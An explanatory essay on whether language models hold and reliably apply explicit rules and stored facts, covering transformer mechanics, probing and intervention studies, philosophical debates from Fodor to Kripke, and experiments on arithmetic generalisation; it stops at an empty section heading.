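# Whether language models can represent and reliably apply explicit rules and stored facts

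## How a language model works, and what counts as a rule or a fact

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every small piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The program is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on large amounts of text sets the weights. Nobody writes a rule of arithmetic or a person's birthplace into them. Trained models can still add numbers and name birthplaces, often correctly. It is an open question whether a model holds these rules and facts in an explicit and consistent form, and whether it applies them every time. Arithmetic is a convenient test case because nobody disputes the right answer to a sum.

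### Tokens and training

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a group of digits. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens. Most tokenisers are built by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This method splits numbers inconsistently. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) notes that 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. Later designs are more regular. Meta's early Llama models give every digit its own token, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three from the left, so that 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. *IGC* (2025), a paper on fitting a calculator into a language model, reports the same left-to-right grouping for Llama 3.1 8B. With this grouping, the place value of a group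 depends on how many digits follow it, which is one source of errors in arithmetic.

The prompt "36+59=" makes four tokens under the three-digit scheme (36, +, 59, =) and six under the single-digit one.

Training uses text that already exists. The network receives the beginning of a passage and outputs probabilities for the next token. An optimisation procedure then shifts every weight slightly, in the direction that would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

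P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training makes this product as large as possible over the whole collection of text. If the collection contains "36+59=95", training raises the probability of 95 after the equals sign. If it contains "The capital of France is Paris", training raises the probability of Paris after "is". Training makes the same kind of adjustment in both cases, without marking the sum as an instance of a general rule or the capital as an isolated fact.

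### One prompt through the network

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input tokens to the probabilities for the next one. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which the pass begins by looking up a learned vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, for each input token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes Gaperon, a model in which each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The input "36+59=" has four tokens, so there are four vectors, one per token position. The vector at each position is called the residual stream because each layer reads it, calculates something and adds the result to it instead of replacing it.

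Every layer has two parts, one of which, attention, moves information between positions. At the "=" position, an attention head (one of several that work in parallel) compares the vector there with the vectors at all positions up to and including "=", and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies those vectors by a learned matrix, averages them using the weights, and adds the result to the vector at "=". Information moves only forward through the text, so the "36" position can't receive anything from "59". Anything that depends on both numbers must be computed at "59" or "=", and only "=", the last position, has access to the whole input.

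The MLP layer transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, simplified a little, it performs the update

x ← x + g(x W_in) W_out

where W_in and W_out are learned matrices and g is a simple non-linear function. One common reading treats this as a memory. Each column of W_in detects a pattern in the vector, and the matching row of W_out is what the layer adds when the pattern is present. A detector could respond, for example, to a 6 and a 9 in the units places and add something that favours answers ending in 5. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares the directions in this space to sliders, each standing for some property, which successive layers push up or down.

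After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "=" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities, pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). Because every component only adds to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final scores as a sum of contributions from all the attention heads, all the MLP layers and the original token vector. So no single component has to contain the answer 95, and several partial methods can contribute to it at once or work against each other. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the process that leads to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and found that it differs from the method taught in school.

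The forward pass ends in probabilities, and the software around the network then picks a token. *Failure by Interference* (2025) gives the two usual methods: take the most probable token, or sample, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so sampling can produce a wrong answer even when the right one is the most probable. If the right answer is 95 and it has a probability of 98 per cent, about one draw in fifty will be wrong. Singh and Strouse avoided this in their arithmetic tests by always taking the most probable token, which leaves only the errors where that token is wrong. The software then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text. A model that writes numbers one digit at a time must therefore produce the 9 of 95 before the 5.

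### Rules and facts

A rule, such as addition, is a finite procedure that determines the correct answer for an unlimited range of inputs. A fact is a particular association, such as a person's birthplace, that a system has to store because no rule produces it. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) makes the same distinction. It is better for a network to learn how to add than to store a list of sums, but it probably has to memorise the name of the French capital. Ordinary language needs both, since "jump" becomes "jumped" by rule but "went" has to be memorised as the past tense of "go".

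A rule can be much shorter than a list of the cases it covers, but a collection of facts usually can't be shortened much. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a table of their sums would fit in a small book. For pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, the table would need 10²⁰ entries. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, count 10¹⁴ possible problems in the addition of just seven two-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain. The same short procedure for adding covers all of these cases. Recording the birthplaces of a million people, however, takes about a million entries, because knowing all the others gives at best a hint about the last one (a surname may suggest a country).

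Farné and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this difference. Each training example is a random vector with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a hidden rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the vector's entries. With probability ε, a coin flip decides the label, and the example counts as a fact. The learner is never told which labels came from the coin. The researchers test the rule on new vectors, but they have to test the facts on the training vectors, because no learner can predict an unseen coin flip better than chance.

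Learning a rule can conflict with memorizing facts that break it. A penalty on large weights is a standard way to stop a network from fitting accidents in its data. In this model, the penalty can improve performance on the rule while damaging recall of the facts, because a fact that breaks the pattern is indistinguishable from a mislabelled example. This shows why one training process need not serve both goals equally well. It does not establish a law about language models, since the mathematics covers much simpler learners than transformers, and in an image experiment the representations from deeper networks reduced the conflict considerably.

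We can learn more from an error in applying a rule than from an error in recalling a fact. If a model gives the wrong birthplace for someone, one entry is wrong, and we learn little about whether it will get the next person's right. The procedure for addition has no separate entry for 36+59 that could be missing, so if the model gets that sum wrong, either a step failed or the model produced the answer some other way.

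### Column addition

The reference procedure for arithmetic is the one that children learn. Write the two numbers one above the other, aligned on the right, and start with a carry of 0. In the rightmost column, add the two digits and the carry. Write down the units digit of the result and carry its tens digit to the next column on the left. Repeat until no columns remain, and if a carry of 1 is left over, write it in front. In symbols, with aᵢ and bᵢ for the digits in column i (counting from 0 on the right) and cᵢ for the carry into that column:

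digit written = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

next carry cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 10, otherwise 0

For 478 + 356 the steps are:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 and 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 and 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 and 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 834. Every column uses the same step, which has only 200 possible inputs, because there are 100 pairs of digits and the carry is either 0 or 1. People usually memorise the one-digit sums, though they could also work them out by counting. Someone who knows these sums can use the procedure to add numbers of any length.

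Carrying makes addition harder than it looks. 499 + 500 is 999 and 499 + 501 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one input by one changes every digit of the output. Any method that treats the columns separately will fail on such cases, however well it does on sums without carries. The standard procedure also works from right to left, while a language model writes from left to right, so a model that answers without writing out intermediate steps must work out all the carries before it writes the first digit.

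### Where a rule or a fact can be held

When a user asks a chatbot for Marie Curie's birthplace, the answer "Warsaw" may come from the weights, where training left some trace of the association. Beckmann gives the example of a detailed biography of Michael Jordan that a model writes from a short request. The request does not contain these details, so the weights must supply them. If the user has pasted an encyclopedia entry above the question, attention can retrieve the answer from that text. The software around the model may also search a database and provide the results. Similarly, the weights may carry out a procedure for addition, the prompt may spell one out, or a calculator program may do the sum.

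Where a rule or fact is stored affects how it can be used and corrected. Weights apply to every conversation, and correcting them takes further training or a direct edit. Text in the prompt is easy to correct, but it has no effect once it is removed, and instructions for column addition do nothing unless the weights enable the model to follow them. An outside calculator adds exactly, but the model must still send it the right numbers and copy the result. Some designs fall in between, such as *IGC*, which puts the calculator inside the network.

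A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input to the forward passes that follow. To add 478 and 356, it might write that 8 and 6 make 14, put down 4 and carry 1, then move on to the tens, so that no single pass has to handle more than one column. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so writing out the steps helps with longer sums by spreading the work over more passes. However, a mistake in an early step stays in the text and feeds into later ones. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish this written reasoning from the steps a model takes "in its head", within one forward pass, and they give cases where the written reasoning does not match the internal computation.

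### Probes and causal interventions

To find out what happens within a forward pass, researchers have to examine the vectors. One tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off them. Researchers run a trained model on many inputs, collect the vectors at some layer, label each with the property of interest, and train the classifier to predict the labels (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), such work catalogued many kinds of information present in networks between 2016 and 2019.

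Levy and Geva fed the numbers up to 2,000 to Llama 3 8B, trained probes on 1,800 of them and tested the probes on the other 200. Each digit position had its own probe, which mapped the model's vector to a point on a circle with the digits 0 to 9 spaced evenly around it. From the third layer on, the probes together recovered all the digits of a number 91 per cent of the time on average. A probe for the whole number at once succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

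The probe's success shows that these digits can be read from the model's vectors, but not that the model calculates with them, because the probe and the model are trained separately. Belinkov reports two experiments that illustrate this problem. In one, Hewitt and Liang replaced the labels with random ones and found that flexible probes could still score well by memorising. In the other, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property never varied, so that it was useless for the task, and a probe could still learn to read it from the models' vectors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses.

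Testing such a hypothesis requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change or remove something inside the model and check whether the output changes as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. When they suppressed the internal components that represented Texas and activated the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model had used the state as an intermediate step in answering this question.

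Levy and Geva ran the same kind of test on their digits. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375+0=" and, at layer 3, flipped the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact intended number 10 per cent of the time for the tens digit, and 15 per cent for the units and for the hundreds. About half the answers came close. Random replacement would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, so the digit directions clearly play a part, but the probes' 91 per cent accuracy would have been a poor guide to how much the answer depends on them. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the number in some other form, or that part of the information had moved on before layer 3.

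## What it means to represent a rule explicitly

Levy and Geva's intervention changed the digits that go into a sum. Before asking whether a model also contains the rule for adding them, we need to separate three things people can mean when they say a system has a rule. The system's behavior may just match the rule. The system may embody the rule, meaning that its parts carry it out because of how they are built. Or it may contain a structure that stands for the rule and that other parts of the system read before they act.

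### Behaving, embodying and consulting

Behaviour that agrees with a rule is weak evidence that a system represents that rule. A rubber band conforms to the rule "if pulled, then stretch" without containing that rule (Cummins, 1986, *Inexplicit Information*). Any finite set of answers also agrees with many different rules, which is the starting point of the plus and quus argument in the next section.

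Suppose a pocket calculator adds in decimal, column by column. One part of its adding circuit combines two digits, and another passes the carry to the left. If the carry connection broke, 478 + 356 would come out as 724 instead of 834. The working circuit therefore has the structure of the procedure, as well as giving the right answers. However, it contains no description of column addition for another part to read. Cummins calls a hardwired program of this kind "embodied" rather than represented.

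The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a harder case, in which the designer of a chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing that queen around the board, yet nothing in the rival program amounted to a rule about the queen. Cummins describes several ways the habit could arise. The program might consider its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, few opening moves will score well enough, and the program will turn to the queen too soon. Alternatively, it might control the centre so poorly that good opponents always leave the queen as the only defender of its knights. The habit would then depend on the opponents as much as on the program, and could disappear against someone who played differently.

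The program might also contain the instruction "if it is early, deploy the queen" and execute it. Cummins still denies that such a program believes it should deploy the queen early, because the program cannot use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or revise it in light of evidence. A rule stored in memory could be used and revised in these ways, but a system that stores a rule may still be unable to carry it out.

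Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that our intuitions conflict about when stored information counts as explicit. On a structural view, information is explicit if a definite symbol or part carries it. On a process view, explicitness depends on how readily the system can use the information. Kirsh proposed a process criterion: the system must be able to recover the information in constant time, without a computation that grows with the problem. For example, most readers can see at once that 3,599 is odd but would have to work out that it equals 59 × 61, although the digits determine both facts. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes an intermediate position, which keeps a structural requirement and treats explicitness as a matter of degree. By Kirsh's criterion, information that only a very flexible probe can extract may not be explicit for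 the network.

### The systematicity argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument that minds need explicit structure. Their target was connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units explain how the mind works. The argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs.
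2. This holds so generally that a theory of the mind has to explain it, not just allow for it.
3. A symbol system explains it. Both thoughts consist of the same parts, and the operation that assembles one can assemble the other.
4. A neural network, considered only as a network, does not explain it, because a designer could just as easily connect the units so that it handled one thought and not the other.
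5. If the designer arranges the units so that they do form structured symbols, the network is a way of implementing a symbol system, and the symbols still do the explaining.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or describes only how a symbolic system is implemented. The argument also applies to arithmetic. We would hesitate to say a child could add if the child could do 36 + 59 but had no idea how to do 59 + 36.

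*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn, that specialised networks can be more systematic than they claimed and that people can be less so. The contrast between steps 3 and 4 is also open to question, because symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity. A programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts "dogs chase cats" and rejects "cats chase dogs". Griffiths and colleagues also cite findings that newer architectures did not solve the problem by themselves, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data could still generalise unsystematically. They see better results in large language models and in networks given special practice at combining familiar parts, as in Lake and Baroni's meta-learning experiment.

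Paul Smolensky's reply was a construction. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding* (1990), he showed how a network could hold a structured thought in a single pattern of activity. Each word has a vector f and each role in the sentence has a vector r. The network binds a word to its role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, written f ⊗ r, and adds the results:

dogs chase cats = f(dogs) ⊗ r(chaser) + f(chase) ⊗ r(action) + f(cats) ⊗ r(chased)

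If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles, multiplying the sum by r(chaser) gives back exactly f(dogs), because the other terms vanish. Swapping the two role vectors gives "cats chase dogs". The entries of the sum can mix all three words, so that no single unit stands for "dogs", but the word can still be recovered. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this makes systematicity possible without making it necessary. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain why all human minds are systematic. For someone examining a trained network, Smolensky's construction implies that a symbol might be a direction in the vectors rather than any one component.

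In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that rules operate over variables, and that a variable must accept any value, including values the learner has never met in that position. One of his examples is the rule "the output equals the input". If a simple network learns to copy binary numbers from even numbers only, which all end in 0, it will also put 0 in the last place when given an odd number, because training has only adjusted the weights leading to that output unit to produce 0. A system that represented the rule as output = x, where x is any input, would copy odd numbers correctly too.

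### The past tense of English verbs

The first long dispute over these ideas was about the past tense of English verbs. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. The network used the same single layer of adjustable weights for regular and irregular verbs. They trained it first on ten common verbs, then added 410 more. It then began to regularise irregular verbs it had previously got right, much as children say "goed" after a period of saying "went". Rumelhart and McClelland took this as evidence that a learner can behave as if it followed the rule "add -ed" without containing the rule.

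Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that the network did not behave that way reliably. For verbs not in its training set, it turned "mail" into "membled" and produced no output for "jump". A rule that attaches a suffix to any verb stem would handle both, but the network depended on how similar a new verb sounded to those it had learned. Sound was also not enough to determine some past tenses, since "ring" and "wring" sound the same but become "rang" and "wrung". The childlike stage followed a sudden expansion of the training set from ten verbs to 420, and Pinker and Prince doubted that children's experience changes like this. They preferred an account with a rule for regular verbs and a memory for irregular ones.

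The failure on "jump" is the most telling of these because "jump" is an ordinary regular verb, and a variable for the verb stem would have accepted it like any other. But that failure came from one early network, and Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell, in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), found that a later type of network avoided many of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. Even so, no amount of testing on verbs alone would settle whether the newer network contains a rule for the past tense.

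### Four criteria

The arguments so far suggest four things to look for inside a network:

- Location: researchers can identify the structure that carries the rule, whether it is a component, a direction in the vectors or a pattern spread over many units.
- Variables: the structure works with any value in its open places, including values that never appeared there in training.
- Reuse: the same structure is at work on all inputs to which the rule applies, so that 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 do not depend on separate mechanisms.
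- Intervention: changing the structure changes the behaviour in the way that the rule predicts.

If Dennett's chess program brings its queen out early because of how it scores moves or how its opponents play, it fails the first test, because no part of it represents bringing the queen out early. The past-tense network also fails, because it has no slot that can hold an arbitrary verb stem. A calculator's adding circuit passes all four tests, even though it adds without consulting a stored rule. To show that a system consults a rule, an experimenter has to replace the part that represents the rule, leave the machinery that reads it unchanged, and find that the system now follows the new rule.

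Whether a system consults a rule or only embodies it matters more for correction than for reliability. A wired adder embodies its rule and is about as reliable as a machine can be, but changing that rule requires rebuilding the mechanism. If a system consults a rule, changing the rule in one place should change its behaviour everywhere.

### Symbolic mechanisms in Llama 3.1

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that language models meet such criteria, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their main task has the form that Marcus and colleagues used in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. A prompt contains two complete triples of random tokens and the first two tokens of another triple. In one example, the complete triples are "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and the incomplete one is "ks ixe".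 These triples follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the pattern ABB, it would be "ixe". Because the tokens are arbitrary, associations between particular tokens don't help. Llama 3.1 70B answered 95 per cent of these prompts correctly.

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads complete the unfinished triple. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third token of each complete triple with the other two. They compare the tokens themselves but pass on mainly the position of the match. In "iac ilege iac", the third token matches the first, so it receives the label A. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt read these labels from the earlier triples and predict that the next label will also be A. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token labeled A in the unfinished triple and copy it to the output. The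 label works as a pointer because it is stored in one place and refers to a token stored in another. This requires the model to bind labels to tokens, and Yang and colleagues assume that it does so by adding an identifying vector to the residual stream at each token's position.

To test the proposal, they paired each ABA prompt with an ABB prompt made from the same tokens. The partner of the example above contains "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks". The third token of each complete triple is the same in both prompts, but its label differs. The correct answer is also "ks" in both. The researchers then copied internal activity from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the copied activity represented only tokens, the model should still answer "ks". If it represented the label B, the model should shift towards the second token of the unfinished triple, "ixe", which is not the right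 answer to either prompt. They measured the shift as

s = [z′(ixe) − z′(ks)] − [z(ixe) − z(ks)]

where z is a token's score before the intervention and z′ its score afterwards.

The predicted shift appeared at the third token of the complete triples in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. A separate test kept the rule the same but swapped the two tokens of the unfinished triple. Its results suggested that a later stage, also at the end of the prompt, handles actual tokens. Only a small share of the heads in each region produced these effects, and they attended largely to the positions the proposal predicted.

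In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these heads. As they removed the highest-scoring heads of each type, the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to disable almost all the model's attention heads to get the same result.

This is good evidence on location and intervention. It also partly supports consultation, because the intervention replaced the labels and left the later heads to act on them. But the score s measures a shift in preference, which can be positive even when the model's top answer stays the same. In the earlier version, the interventions and removals each used 20 prompts. For the interventions, the researchers kept only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so these tests reveal little about the 5 per cent of cases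 where it failed. The task also supplies its rule in the prompt, whereas "36+59=" supplies none. A model that can pick up ABA from two examples may therefore have no explicit rule for addition in its weights.

### Objections and later experiments

The labels are not entirely abstract. When Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the first two groups of heads across prompts, the outputs were similar mainly by label but also retained some information about the particular tokens. The researchers conclude that the model probably implements their proposal approximately, and suggest that this could explain why the subject matter of a problem sometimes affects a model's reasoning. Marcus's variables would not have this weakness. Griffiths and colleagues offer a more cautious use of the word "symbolic", in which a symbolic system may correctly describe the problem that a network solves while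 the mechanism inside only approximates that system. Taylor Webb, the senior author on Yang and colleagues' paper, also co-wrote the article by Griffiths and colleagues.

Models reuse the same mechanism across tokens, but perhaps not across tasks. Yang and colleagues studied 13 models from four families and added analogies between letter strings and between words. They found similar stages in three of the families, but the results for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, were unclear. In slides about the work, they add that different tasks may involve different heads. If so, a model has several mechanisms of the same design rather than one that handles every pattern of this kind.

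Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tried to reproduce the mechanism by training small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Symbol abstraction heads appeared, but the other two types did not. The networks applied the rule by gradually rotating the vectors at the last position until the output stage could read the right token from them. This is at best a partial replication, and it isn't independent, because Webb is an author of both papers. Another workshop paper, *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and complete it.

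Li and Webb's experiments are more informative about the difference between behaving according to a rule and representing it. Li and Webb averaged the model's activity at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, then subtracted one average from its activity on new prompts and added the other. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of prompts on which the model then gave exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the flip rate when the model first reached 95 per cent accuracy was only 5 per cent with two rules, compared with 95 per cent with ten. The two-rule model was getting the answers right some other way, although much longer training raised its flip rate too.

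Li and Webb found the same kind of shortcut with a behavioural test. They trained some models on data in which each token appeared only as A or only as B, then tested them with the roles reversed. Models with a small vocabulary did well on familiar arrangements but failed on the reversed ones, while models with a larger vocabulary did well on both. Models seem more likely to learn a rule from varied data because shortcuts are less useful there.

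The flip rate also has a limitation. A network without attention reached 100 per cent too, but there the intervention changed the whole internal vector at every layer. This result shows that something in the network distinguishes the two rules and affects the answer, but not where it is or how it works, which Li and Webb leave open.

A component can also drive behaviour without representing a concept consistently. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) examined function vectors, which are summed outputs of the attention heads that most affect how a model continues a series of examples. They presented each of seven relations, such as a word and its opposite, in open-ended English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. The heads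 that represented a relation most consistently across formats were mostly not the ones used to build the function vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads of each kind did not overlap.

When added to a prompt ending with "salty", a function vector for opposites taken from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one taken from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. A vector built from the more consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" in every case, by between 35 and 54 points.

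This matters for Llama's symbolic induction heads because Yang and colleagues found that they are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two scores. Opiełka and colleagues did not test the ABA and ABB patterns, so those heads may behave more consistently on them. Repeating the intervention with different separators, layouts and wording in the prompts would test this directly.

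## Following a rule and agreeing with it so far

Researchers need evidence about a network's internal structure to find a rule inside it, but most arithmetic tests measure only its answers. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument that answers alone cannot establish which rule someone is following. Researchers now use his argument to criticise how the field tests language models.

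### Plus and quus

Kripke set out the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic asks how you know that this answer fits what you meant by "plus" in the past. Perhaps you meant a different function, quus, which *Meaning and Rule-Following* quotes from Kripke's book:

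x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

If you meant quus, the answer in keeping with your past use is 5. The sceptic does not dispute that 68 and 57 make 125. The doubt is about which function your word stood for. The number 57 has no special role either, because for anyone's history of sums there is a cutoff just beyond it. The argument has these steps:

1. You have done only finitely many additions, and none of them involved a number of 57 or more.
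2. Plus and quus give the same answers to all of them.
3. If you meant plus, some fact about you made it so, and that fact also makes 125 the answer you ought to give now.
4. No fact about you picks out plus over quus.
5. So there is no fact that you meant plus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, without endorsing it.

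Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny. *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, by Sider, quotes the key passage. Kripke grants there that he meant to apply the same function as before, but asks which function that was, given that he had given himself only finitely many examples. Saying that you learned a general procedure, such as counting the two groups together, doesn't help, because you have also counted only finitely many things, so the sceptic can ask the same question about "count".

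Most replies therefore attack step 4 or step 3. One reply to step 4 is that you were already disposed to answer 125 before you ever worked out 68 + 57. Kripke objected that people's dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and nobody thinks the function they mean includes those mistakes. To set the mistakes aside, we would already have to know which function they meant. A disposition also determines only what you would say, while step 3 requires something that makes an answer right.

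Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus, so we should assume that people mean plus. Simplicity is a sensible way to choose between two hypotheses when one of them is true. But the sceptic claims that there is no fact for either hypothesis to describe, and one hypothesis being simpler doesn't create such a fact.

In his own reply, Kripke accepts step 5 and looks for the standard of correctness in the community instead of the individual. Other people correct a child who answers 5, and they say the child means plus once the child's answers agree with theirs. On this view, as *Rule Following* explains, the ongoing practice is all there is to meaning something by a word. This view accounts for how we use words like "correct", but the sceptic can raise the same doubt about the community, because all of humanity has also done only finitely many sums. Some of Wittgenstein's interpreters reject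 this framing altogether. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that Wittgenstein wanted to show that it is a mistake to demand a simple theory of rules, and that he never meant to produce a paradox.

### The question that experiments can answer

Experiments can test which function a language model computes on new inputs, but not what would make that function addition. If someone trains a network on sums of numbers below 57 and then gives it 68 + 57, the weights already determine whether it outputs 125, 5, or something else, provided that the software always picks the most probable token. We can check that output without knowing what would make the network's function addition, because we have chosen addition as the standard.

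The three replies to Kripke are more useful here. The experiment measures the network's dispositions. Simplicity matters because many functions fit the same training data, and a training method is more likely to produce some of them than others. This tendency, called an inductive bias, determines whether a network trained on small numbers extends the pattern as plus or as something like quus. The community determines which answers count as correct.

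Testing can't remove all doubt, since a network that has passed a million tests might fail on the next input. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, notes that we also test children and computer chips, which gives us an "operational guarantee" that they follow the rule but doesn't answer the sceptic. With chips, engineers can also rely on their knowledge of how an adding circuit works.

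In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to score models. A model's training data is a finite history of use, and a benchmark of new questions only adds a finite number of further cases, so a high score does not show that the model has acquired the rule. They add that a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements, without the continuing correction that a community gives a speaker. They would rather test whether a model can form a general formula and apply it to new numbers.

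Barman and colleagues' warning about benchmarks is sound, particularly when the test questions resemble the training data. But they also write that the plus and quus problem predicts a collapse on longer sums, which does not follow. Kripke's argument applies equally to a perfect calculator, whose past answers also agree with infinitely many functions. It implies only that past success doesn't guarantee later success.

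### Sums longer than any in training

Experiments can test whether models do fail. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned several small pretrained models on 50,000 addition problems each, with numbers up to a set length, and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Lengths seen in training | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
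|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67 | 15.85 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60 | 13.60 | 2.29 |

Barman and colleagues call this drop a cliff. The rule is the same for 15 digits and for 17, so a system that had learned it should stay accurate, or at worst become less accurate gradually as memory or precision ran short.

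They also tried giving the models better representations of numbers. One method added a numerical code to each number's tokens and trained the model to track things like carries. With it, Qwen3-0.6B scored 73 per cent on numbers one or two digits longer than in training, but only 10 per cent on numbers three or four digits longer. Another method labelled each digit with its column but gave no help with carrying, and it raised the score on the longest numbers from 0 to 34 per cent.

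This last result suggests that part of the cliff comes from the models' trouble lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues see it as support for their view, because the labels supply an inductive bias that the examples did not. They also acknowledge that longer sums test two abilities at once, representing a longer number and applying the procedure to it, and that their experiments do not fully separate them. The models had at most 7 billion weights, so we can infer little from the cliff about where the largest models fail.

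Barman and colleagues tested what one of these models, the trained Llama-3.2-1B, had computed. They gave it 12,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 999 and fitted linear probes to its internal vectors to look for residues, the remainders after division by a fixed number. The residue of a number modulo 10 is its last digit, and the residue of a + b is the last digit of the answer.

The probes recovered the last digit of the first number 87.0 per cent of the time and that of the second 98.1 per cent. Just before the model answered, they recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They identified whether the sum was odd or even only 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After the training that added numerical codes, the probes recovered the last digit of the sum 84.8 per cent of the time, but the model trained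 this way also failed on longer numbers.

Although the probe found only the two inputs in the ordinary model, the model got 94 per cent of sums of familiar lengths right, so it must have worked out their last digits somehow. The last digit may have been in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the model, which writes from left to right, may not have worked it out until it was about to write it. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yao Yan (2025) found that probes could read the sums of individual digits and the carries from the middle layers of a larger model, Llama 3 8B. The result for the second model, where the last digit of the sum was readable and the cliff remained, is more secure.

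### A gap in the training data

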